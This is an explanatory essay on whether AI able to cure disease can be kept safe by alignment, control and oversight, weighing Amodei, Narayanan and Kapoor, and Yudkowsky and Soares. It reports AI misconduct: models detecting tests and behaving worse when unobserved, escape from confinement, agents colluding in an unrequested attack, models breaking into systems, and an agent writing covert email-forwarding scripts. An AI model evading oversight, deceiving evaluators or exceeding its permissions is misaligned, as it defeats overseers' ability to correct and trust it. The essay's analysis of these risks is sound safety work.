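# Whether AI can be powerful enough to cure disease and still be kept safe by control and oversight

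## The charge of inconsistency and the reply to it

Executives at artificial intelligence (AI) companies often say that AI will cure cancer, and some expect it to defeat most other diseases and slow ageing as well. Some of these executives also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either through people who misuse it or through its own actions. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to expect the cures without the catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey chapter on the dangers of AI, the capabilities that create the risks could also lengthen healthy life.

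Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the AI whose dangers worry him is the same AI from which he expects enormous medical advances. He repeats the definition from an earlier essay that forecast those advances. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It works alone on a task for days or weeks, orders materials, directs experiments and operates laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Nearly all of these abilities would help both a cancer laboratory and someone who wanted to do damage on a large scale.

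### The charge

Critics who notice this overlap accuse the optimists of inconsistency. Set out in steps, the accusation runs:

1. Curing ageing, or most disease, takes AI of very great capability.
2. AI of that capability could cause a catastrophe.
3. So whoever expects the cures should expect the danger too.

Michael Nielsen (2025) comes close to making the charge of inconsistency in *ASI existential risk*, when discussing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He imagines a doomsday cultist asking such a system to design a lethal virus. One objection is that the AI would add little to what the cultist could find in the scientific literature. Nielsen answers that people can say this if they think AI will never be very capable, but anyone who expects it to resemble a team of brilliant scientific advisers "must rely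 on guardrails built into the system, not any fundamental lack of capability."

Nielsen rules out only one combination of beliefs, that AI will be strong enough to transform medicine and too weak to be dangerous. The charge of inconsistency succeeds against anyone who holds both beliefs. Whether it succeeds against anyone else depends on what "danger" means in the last step of the argument. If it means that a system able to do enormous harm will exist, the conclusion follows from the two premises. If it means that the harm will probably happen, the conclusion does not follow, because the premise is only that such an AI *could* cause a catastrophe.

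The premise about catastrophe has serious support. Amodei asks his readers to picture a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, and judges that it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He answers the objection that an AI has no body by arguing that it could take control of existing robots, and that people already do work for others they have never met. The Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* adds that few existing things could end civilisation if they "tried", so before building one people should ask why it would *not* be dangerous, and should worry even before they have a theory of what it would want. This argument puts the burden of proof on optimists, who can still try to meet it.

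Amodei accepts the conclusion in its weaker sense. He expects AI to bring both danger and cures, and sees no contradiction in that. In June 2026 he wrote that biological risks may soon follow the cybersecurity risks revealed by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, and that serious risks from AI autonomy may come soon after.

### The reply

Amodei's reason is the usual reply to the charge. Capability gives a system the power to do harm, but harm happens only if something else goes wrong: the system has a bad aim, a bad person uses it, or the restraints that should have caught a mistake fail. A hospital pharmacy stocks enough opioids to kill a great many patients, but nobody concludes from the stock alone that it will. This comparison makes the reply look a little stronger than it is, because an AI might try to get around its restraints and opioids cannot. Amodei's claim includes the condition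 "if it chose to", so for him the danger depends on how likely an AI is to make that choice, and under what conditions.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction by making bioweapons and building drones. This route requires an AI that is both competent and misaligned, so people trying to prevent it work either to halt development before AI becomes that competent or to make sure that its aims are acceptable when it does.

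However, a "bad aim" need not be a hostile one. In the same pathway, the AI can cause a catastrophe without intending to, by making and carrying out plans that end in one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards could fail, likewise argues that neither consciousness nor hostility is necessary, since a badly specified objective can be enough. Anyone who gives the reply therefore has to do more than show that the AI will not be hostile to people.

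### The terms, applied to one laboratory

An AI system running experiments on a new cancer drug might propose molecules, order reagents, operate the laboratory's robots, read the results and plan the next round.

An AI system's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, whatever its permissions or inclinations. A system that can predict which molecules will poison a patient, in order to avoid them, can probably also find molecules that poison people. Its knowledge is therefore *dual use*, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on earlier work on model evaluation, separate ability from propensity. Proof that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it would attempt the task.

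*Alignment* is the degree to which the system's aims match what its developers and users intend. If the cancer system is well aligned, it tries to find a drug that helps patients. If it is badly aligned, it might try to score well on a laboratory test used as a proxy for helping patients, and might leave out toxicity results that would end the project.

*Control* means limiting the system, monitoring it and being able to stop it, in order to prevent serious harm even if alignment has failed. In the laboratory, it might consist of a list of reagents the system cannot order, a log of every command to the robots, and an off switch for the staff. *Oversight* means that people, or other systems they trust, check what the AI does and produces, as when a toxicologist reads the safety data before any patient receives the drug. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the person who checks must have good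 enough evidence to judge by, enough time to study it, and the authority and practical means to change what happens next. A signature on an approval form is therefore not enough by itself. A toxicologist who has the authority to reject protocols but must get through four hundred by Friday does not have time to study the evidence.

*Misuse* is harm done by people whose AI does what they ask. For example, a chemist on the staff might ask for help making a nerve agent, and the system helps. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer constrain, correct or stop the system. This could happen if it copied itself to outside servers that the laboratory can't switch off.

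Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on losing control never defines control. They propose a wider meaning, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this sense, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and long before superintelligence. A hospital might keep a working off switch yet depend so heavily on the system that nobody could develop the next drug once it was off. Most arguments about catastrophe concern the narrower meaning, but the wider one also covers cases where people can stop a machine and still not get the result they wanted from it.

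Alignment is supposed to remove an AI's bad aims, and control and oversight are supposed to limit the damage where alignment has failed. Misuse requires additional safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests and rules about who gets access.

Restrictions of this kind can hinder medical work. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI who carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer, gives an example in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it feared that people might use the model to develop bioweapons and initially blocked it from answering most basic questions in biology. The company called the measure temporary, but Pierson writes that in the meantime the model was far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. An AI that can't answer questions about biology is safer in one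 respect but can't cure disease, so those who make the reply have to promise a system that is powerful, safe and still free enough to do the medical work.

### The capability-control gap

How much restraint is enough depends on what it has to restrain. Sienicki and Sienicki express this relationship as a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI in a given deployment at time t. C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what the AI does. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. Suppose a new version of the cancer system designs ten times as many experiments a week while the safety board still reads the same number of protocols. More of the work then goes ahead without a real check, and in a loose sense G has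 grown.

Sienicki and Sienicki themselves insist that the equation holds only in a loose sense, and they call it "conceptual notation". The two quantities have no common scale. Nobody knows how to subtract a safety board's diligence from a model's skill in chemistry, and rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a single score could hide a weakness in one critical place behind improvements elsewhere. Excellent monitoring of the laboratory's robots, for instance, could mask the lack of any check on what the system orders from suppliers.

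Even with a valid scale, knowing whether the gap was widening or narrowing would not settle whether the arrangement was safe. Safeguards can remain more than adequate for some time as the gap widens, or remain inadequate as it narrows. Sienicki and Sienicki offer neither a threshold of safety nor a probability of catastrophe, and they do not claim to have shown that capability is outpacing control.

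The notation does help with a more practical comparison between how often a system changes and how long people need to respond. If the laboratory updates its AI every month and a proper safety assessment takes three months, each assessment will describe a version that the staff no longer use, unless they delay the update until the assessment is finished. This fits the reply's claim that capability alone does not determine risk, since a model that is manageable under tight permissions may be dangerous under loose ones. That claim leaves open whether the people in charge will keep the permissions tight.

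### Possible, achievable, likely

The sentence "powerful AI can be safe" has three readings, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- *Possible*: a system could exist that is capable enough to cure most disease and does not cause a catastrophe.
- *Achievable*: people could build and run such a system with the methods of alignment, control and oversight that they already know.
- *Likely*: people will in fact do so, and no catastrophe will come from AI along the way.

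Taken literally, the charge of inconsistency is that the two beliefs contradict each other. It can be rebutted by describing one coherent situation in which both are true, such as a cancer-curing AI with good aims, honest users and working safeguards. The "possible" reading of the reply is therefore enough to rebut the literal charge.

It does not win much. A passenger with no training might possibly land an airliner, and nobody boards a plane on the strength of that. To expect cures without catastrophe is to hold a belief about what will happen, and only the "likely" reading supports it. Showing that safety is achievable would not close the distance, because people who know how to do a thing safely may still skip steps under pressure, and one careful laboratory does not make its rivals careful. (Strictly, safety could be likely without being achievable by present methods, if researchers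 find better ones in time. The forecast would then rest on discoveries that nobody has yet made.)

Some of the most pessimistic writers grant the possibility outright. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they deny that anyone will get the benefits by rushing. Nielsen accepts that current work may well produce an aligned superintelligence, but calls it an "AI control fallacy" to equate controlling such a system with being safe from it. Amodei goes beyond possibility to likelihood, writing that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. A forecast of cures without catastrophe therefore also needs some estimate of whether people will act that way.

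Amodei holds that developers and governments can keep powerful AI safe through alignment and control if they take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence built in haste would escape any such restraint and kill everyone. Nielsen sees the power itself as the problem, because a deep understanding of biology can supply the means of mass death even when the AI that provides it is obedient. Others question whether medicine needs AI of this kind. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky calls the cure a false promise used to justify a dangerous race. Pierson points out in The Atlantic that cancer research has to wait for experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at computer speed however intelligent the AI is.

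## The case that powerful AI can be kept safe by alignment and control

People defend the reply in two different ways. Amodei expects AI to become enormously capable within a few years, and he puts most of his hope in training it to have good aims and watching it closely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less concerned with an AI's aims. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI can do only as much harm as its power allows, and that people can hand over power slowly and with conditions, as they have with other machines.

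### Amodei's forecast of cures

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI might do for the world if everything goes right. He predicts that such AI would enable 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival.

Many biologists doubt that AI will change their field so much, because it can analyse data but cannot produce better data. Amodei answers that he doesn't mean a tool for analysing data. He means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or by instructing human staff, and invents new ways to measure things. His argument for the speed-up goes roughly as follows:

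1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.
2. A shortage of talent limits how often people make these discoveries. The same few researchers tend to make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
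3. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could work on them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often.

He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and somebody has to build the equipment.

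Amodei's argument is weakest on talent. A small group might make most of the discoveries because it has the best laboratories and the most money. Amodei replies that many successful projects were cheap and looked unpromising at first. But his examples are all successes, and they leave out equally clever people who spent their careers on problems they never solved. Amodei also says he didn't use a rigorous method to produce his list of likely cures. The list includes the prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

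His forecast also assumes the AI will be aligned. He lists the limits that people impose among the things that slow medicine down, since many shortcuts would break laws or hurt someone. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to take those shortcuts, and that if the AI is not aligned, "we're back to talking about risks." Fifteen months later, he gave his reasons for expecting alignment to succeed.

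### The defences

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many tasks will learn to pursue it. Amodei thinks this wrongly assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among them. He still considers misalignment a real risk, because developers have trouble predicting what training will produce, and he proposes four defences against it.

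- **Training.** Anthropic trains its model Claude on a written "constitution" of values and explains the reasons behind them. The company believes that a stable character will carry over to new situations better than a list of rules.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers look inside a model to work out what it is computing. They can now pick out tens of millions of internal features that match ideas people understand, and they use these methods to search new models for signs of deception before release.
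- **Monitoring and disclosure.** The company watches how its models behave in real use and publishes the problems it finds, so that others can look for them too.
- **Law.** A careless company can endanger everyone even if the careful ones do everything right, so Amodei wants legislation, starting with rules that make companies disclose their safety practices.

Amodei wants several independent defences because each has gaps. A model might pass every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test. Interpretability could in principle reveal the problem in advance. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding the part that will break next month.

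He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. But the researchers found this by intervening inside the model, which suggests that interpretability can detect at least some problems that ordinary tests miss.

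Amodei has less faith in using AI systems to keep one another in check. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems might all fail in the same way.

None of this prevents misuse. Amodei proposes countering it with guardrails on the models, government rules, and better public defences such as early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. The guardrails include a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks answers related to biological weapons. The classifier makes up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Amodei worries that a competitor could save this money by removing its own classifier, and that no single company can solve the problem by behaving well.

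### From careful building to slower building

Amodei wrote in the same January essay that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable." He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would carry on. But he wanted the democracies to control chip exports to gain a few years' lead, part of which they could use to build more carefully. In June he asked governments for more, calling for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

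By September, Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he says that companies must now slow their development of more capable AI so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

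Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability, testing and running their operations more carefully.

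He says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and he believes that even an extra year or two to study them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In its simple form, this position holds that danger depends on alignment and control, not on capability. But Amodei now writes that a swarm with more capability and "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage. He therefore concedes that danger grows with capability if alignment stays the same.

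A rough formula shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a system's alignment and safeguards fail badly, and let *D(C)* be the damage that a system of capability *C* would do if they failed:

expected damage = p × D(C)

Capability matters because no one expects to get *p* down to zero. If a new model could do ten times as much damage as the old one, its safeguards would have to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected damage the same. They would have to improve even more if *p* rises with capability. Amodei suspects it might, since an AI more powerful than people would have many more possible actions, including ways of hiding what it does.

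The concession is compatible with the reply. Someone can believe, as Amodei does, that capability makes AI more dangerous and that safeguards will improve fast enough if there is time to develop them. But he can no longer treat capability as irrelevant. If his forecast of cures is right, a delay also means that some patients will die of diseases that a faster programme would have cured in time.

### Fourteen days

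On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up with more definite proposals. Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to people who talk as if those odds were fixed, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

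Anthropic's CEO proposes laws on five subjects. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to independent tests, admit outside evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Under the remaining proposal, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable.

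Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Earlier in November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

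The mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how small the offer was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, less than three months. He calls six generations an optimistic guess and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

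In September Amodei wanted an extra year or two. By Häggström's arithmetic, the legal limit Amodei recommends, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation, would add 360 to 540 days over six generations. That is about a year to a year and a half, so it might provide roughly the time he asked for. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised would add only 84 days. Either delay could be shorter in practice, because a company can use the wait to prepare for its next training run. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and he argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

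In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei never explains why he believes careful people can build far more powerful AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice in time if they couldn't. This objection seems right. Amodei gives good reasons to think that careless developers make AI more dangerous, but it doesn't follow that careful ones can make it safe enough. To show that, he would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use.

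### Limiting what the AI has power to do

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on anyone's ability to give an AI the right aims. By "normal" technology they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over decades while remaining under human control. They separate an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot move money out of a bank account. They think a very capable AI becomes dangerous when somebody gives it power or fails to stop it from acquiring power, and they want people to concentrate on preventing that.

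Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from the way businesses adopt machines. A company will rarely let a system run anything important until it has worked reliably on something less important. Philosophers have imagined an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that literal-minded would fail much earlier. If its owners sent it to a shop to fetch paperclips quickly, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and the owners would take it out of service.

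They also point to many existing methods. Engineers in dangerous industries use audits, constant monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. Computer security specialists give each person and program only the access that its job requires. At the cancer laboratory, a system could design molecules better than any chemist without having permission to order reagents. The staff could widen its permissions after its earlier proposals had proved sound.

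Gradual adoption works well against an AI whose faults show up early, but less well against one that behaves properly as long as people are watching, since that system would pass its trials and be given more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after they release a model. They may be right, but Amodei found that a model can recognise a test, which makes the problem harder to solve.

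Companies may also hand over power to AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A maker of self-driving cars has a strong interest in safety because its own passengers would die in crashes, but an AI company that dropped its bioweapons classifier would save money, and strangers would bear most of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to regulate where companies have too little market incentive to be careful. But within a few years, AI companies have already given their models a growing share of the work of building the next models.

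Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through fields where mistakes can kill people, including medicine. A virtual biologist loses much of its speed advantage if a person has to approve each order and experiment. A laboratory might let routine steps through and hold back only the risky ones, but then somebody has to recognise the risky ones reliably. Readers who find Narayanan and Kapoor convincing about safety should therefore expect cures to take longer than Amodei predicts.

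### Useful work from an untrusted model

Limits on power have a further attraction. They could let people get useful work from a model without first finding out whether its aims are good. At the cancer laboratory this would involve four things:

- *Restricting what it can reach.* The model can read the project's data and propose compounds, but has no connection to suppliers or to the outside internet.
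- *Watching what it does.* People, or simpler programs that they trust, keep a record of its actions and look for anything unusual.
- *Checking what it produces.* A chemist examines each compound before anyone makes it, and another team repeats some of the toxicity tests.
- *Keeping the means to stop it.* The staff can shut the model down, and can carry on the project without it.

Several imperfect safeguards can make a strong combination. Suppose that each of the four misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses have nothing to do with one another, all four will miss the same action only once in 10,000 times:

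0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If several safeguards miss problems for the same reason, combining them may work little better than using one alone. The monitors, the chemist and the person in charge of the off switch might, for instance, all depend on the same incomplete records or work under the same deadline. Someone therefore has to find out whether the safeguards would fail together, as well as how many there are.

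Much current research aims to improve such safeguards. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that better methods of oversight may increase the risk if developers use them to push capability past what people can monitor. Suppose the cancer laboratory buys a monitoring system that lets its staff properly review 200 experiments a week, up from 100. The laboratory is safer if it keeps running 100, but if it takes the new system as a reason to run 1,000, 800 a week will go without proper review, when before none did. Amodei's call for pacing has the same weakness, since extra time makes AI safer only if companies use it to work on safety.

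### Reactors and high-containment laboratories

Those who think alignment and control can keep powerful AI safe can point out that people already work with things that could kill a great many people. Nuclear reactors supply electricity to cities. Researchers study some of the deadliest known viruses in sealed laboratories, where they wear suits with their own air supply and fans keep the air flowing inwards.

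The record of containing dangerous things is good but not perfect. Operators at Chernobyl disabled safety systems for a test before the reactor exploded in 1986. In 1978, smallpox virus from a University of Birmingham laboratory infected and killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. These cases suggest that containment can work when people follow the rules, but that they sometimes fail to follow them.

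Unlike a reactor core or a virus, a capable AI might plan to escape its containment. Engineers can test a containment system for a reactor or a virus, measure how often its parts fail, and expect roughly the same failure rate in use. They cannot assume this for an AI whose aims conflict with theirs, because it might behave differently in a test and might look for weak points that a virus could get through only by luck. The measured failure rate would then be too low, perhaps by a lot.

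In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) gives nuclear power as an example of an industry whose operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. AI risk management is much less mature, and he thinks research alone could easily take decades to catch up. He recommends that AI companies adopt rough safeguards early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. This is a sensible way to learn from failures, as long as the early ones are small enough to survive.

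Defenders answer the point about planning by arguing that people already contain other people who plan. A bank employs staff who could steal from it, and intelligence agencies assume that some of their officers may be spies. Both divide up responsibilities, limit access and audit the results. The security methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend grew out of similar problems. The people overseeing AI can also improve by using AI tools of their own.

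An AI is in some respects easier to investigate than a spy. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, change what it believes, and read some of its internal activity. Developers can also try to give it aims that leave it no reason to escape, which no one can do with a virus.

These answers are fairly convincing for a system about as capable as the people and tools that watch it. But no bank has ever had to guard against an embezzler who understood its accounts far better than all its auditors combined. Restrictions and audits would protect much less against an AI with that kind of advantage, and its developers would have to rely mainly on having given it the right aims.

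## The case that oversight fails as AI grows more capable

Yudkowsky and Soares think that permissions and audits could not restrain a superintelligence, and that nobody yet knows how to give one the right aims. They think the usual reply is wrong to treat capability and control as separate questions, because a more capable AI is harder to understand, test and stop. The progress that brings cures closer therefore also weakens the safeguards.

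### Why restraint weakens

Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of this argument in a long list of difficulties on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts the view that Amodei rejects, that a capable system will tend to seek power. He adds that such a system would have reason to look well behaved until it was nearly certain to win. Several of his points explain why ordinary safeguards would not hold it:

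- *Useful abilities are general.* Nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. Yudkowsky argues that the best methods for solving the problems people care about will also solve problems they would rather leave alone.
- *A smarter system has more options.* Its overseers can forbid only the actions that occur to them. He thinks that a system much smarter than people could get out of confinement just by producing text for them to read.
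- *Training has to happen at a safe level.* Developers can't let a lethal system fail and then correct it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.
- *Some problems appear late.* A system too weak to deceive its developers has little reason to try, so honest behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones.

Staff at the cancer laboratory could easily confine a program that only predicts whether a molecule is toxic. But a system that runs the whole research programme has to cope with late deliveries, broken equipment and uncooperative suppliers. If it can find a way around a shortage of reagents, it could also find a way around a rule about which reagents it may order.

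Defenders of control cite nuclear reactors as proof that people can live with dangerous things. Yudkowsky uses the same comparison, but he emphasizes that a reactor core, unlike a sponge that is safe whatever anyone does with it, is safe only while its operators maintain the conditions that stop it from melting down. He believes any AI powerful enough to change the world's situation would be like the core.

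These points give good reason to expect that restraining AI will get harder, but they don't show how quickly. The overseers' tools improve too, and each new model might be only a little more capable than the trusted systems that monitor it. For control to collapse, capability would have to jump, or some problem would have to stay hidden until it was too late to fix. Yudkowsky's example of a jump is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has exact rules and a computer can play practice games very quickly, while an AI learning biology has to wait for cells to grow.

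### The first failure

Yudkowsky does not think the problem is impossible. He expects that researchers with a century and unlimited attempts would work out which ideas succeed. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would also accept a powerful AI that did some enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

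He worries most that people will have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try." Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by studying its failures. After an aeroplane crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and the manufacturer changes the design. AI developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if a misaligned AI is capable enough to kill everyone, nobody will survive to learn from that failure.

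A small chance of failure also adds up. If each dangerous system has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* such systems safely is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each system had a 1% chance of failure, people would get through 50 systems without a failure only about 61% of the time. This calculation assumes that the chance stays constant and that failures are independent, which is probably too pessimistic if early successes show that a method works. But there could easily be many systems. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer gaining it.

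Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much people can learn before the critical try. Amodei's call for pacing assumes they can learn a lot from current models. Yudkowsky agrees that researchers could try to produce dangerous behaviour early, in a model too weak to do much harm. To succeed, they would have to predict every important problem, reproduce them all, and find solutions that still worked in a far more capable system.

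Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model known as "Hacker-Opus", and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The developers learned about a serious weakness in their tests without anyone getting hurt.

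Failures also vary in severity. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between minor deviations, "bounded" losses of control that do serious but containable damage, and losses of control that people cannot contain. If AI systems cause several bounded failures as they become more capable, people will get some of the chances to try again that Yudkowsky thinks they lack. They will get fewer if the most capable systems hide their aims, because the failures people see will then come mainly from systems that are bad at hiding.

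### Patients who are dying now

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that smarter-than-human AI could find cures far sooner than people could, so delaying it would seem to let patients die who could have been saved. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill "exactly the same people", along with everyone else.

They reject the choice between gambling now and giving up the benefits for ever, and recommend three things to do in the meantime:

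- *Ordinary biomedical research.* Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, and researchers have only begun to explore them.
- *Narrow AI.* Systems built for particular scientific tasks could speed up this research without becoming generally smarter than people.
- *Brain preservation.* Technicians could preserve the brains of people who die before a cure arrives, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

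Brain preservation is the least convincing of the three. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly sure that an AI able to offer immortality could also restore a well-preserved brain, but they are guessing about a technology they do not want anyone to build yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares may also be wrong that dying patients would do better to wait. Research that will take ten years is unlikely to help someone with one year to live. If that patient cares only about surviving, a 20% chance that a rushed superintelligence turns out to be safe and finds the cure in time is better than a 2% chance from slower methods. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the chance from superintelligence is close to zero. That reply depends on their argument about the first failure, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that argument.

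However, most people who would bear the risk are not dying. About 60 million people die each year. In a world of 8 billion, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay that lowered the risk by that much would be worth it even if AI could have prevented all of that year's deaths. Someone far more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this calculation, provided that people use the delay to make AI safer.

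Yudkowsky and Soares also object that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. This complaint is fair, but nobody has asked the sick whether they would accept a delay either.

### From experiments to incidents

Until 2026, most of the evidence about AI escaping human control came from experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies covering eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. For each study, three reviewers considered whether it measured the right thing, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment.

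They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. This grade is not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, most of them positive. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and the evidence was on balance against the idea that models understand their own situation. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use, partly because many researchers had strongly prompted their models to misbehave.

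The review could overstate the danger, because it includes some studies for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than dull ones. It could also understate the danger, because it covers only models released up to the middle of 2025. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try, because the strongest evidence may come only after someone has taken the risk.

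The incidents of 2026 provide evidence from outside these staged experiments.

- In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
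- Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as the company disclosed in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- By late September OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to the blogger Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.
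- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

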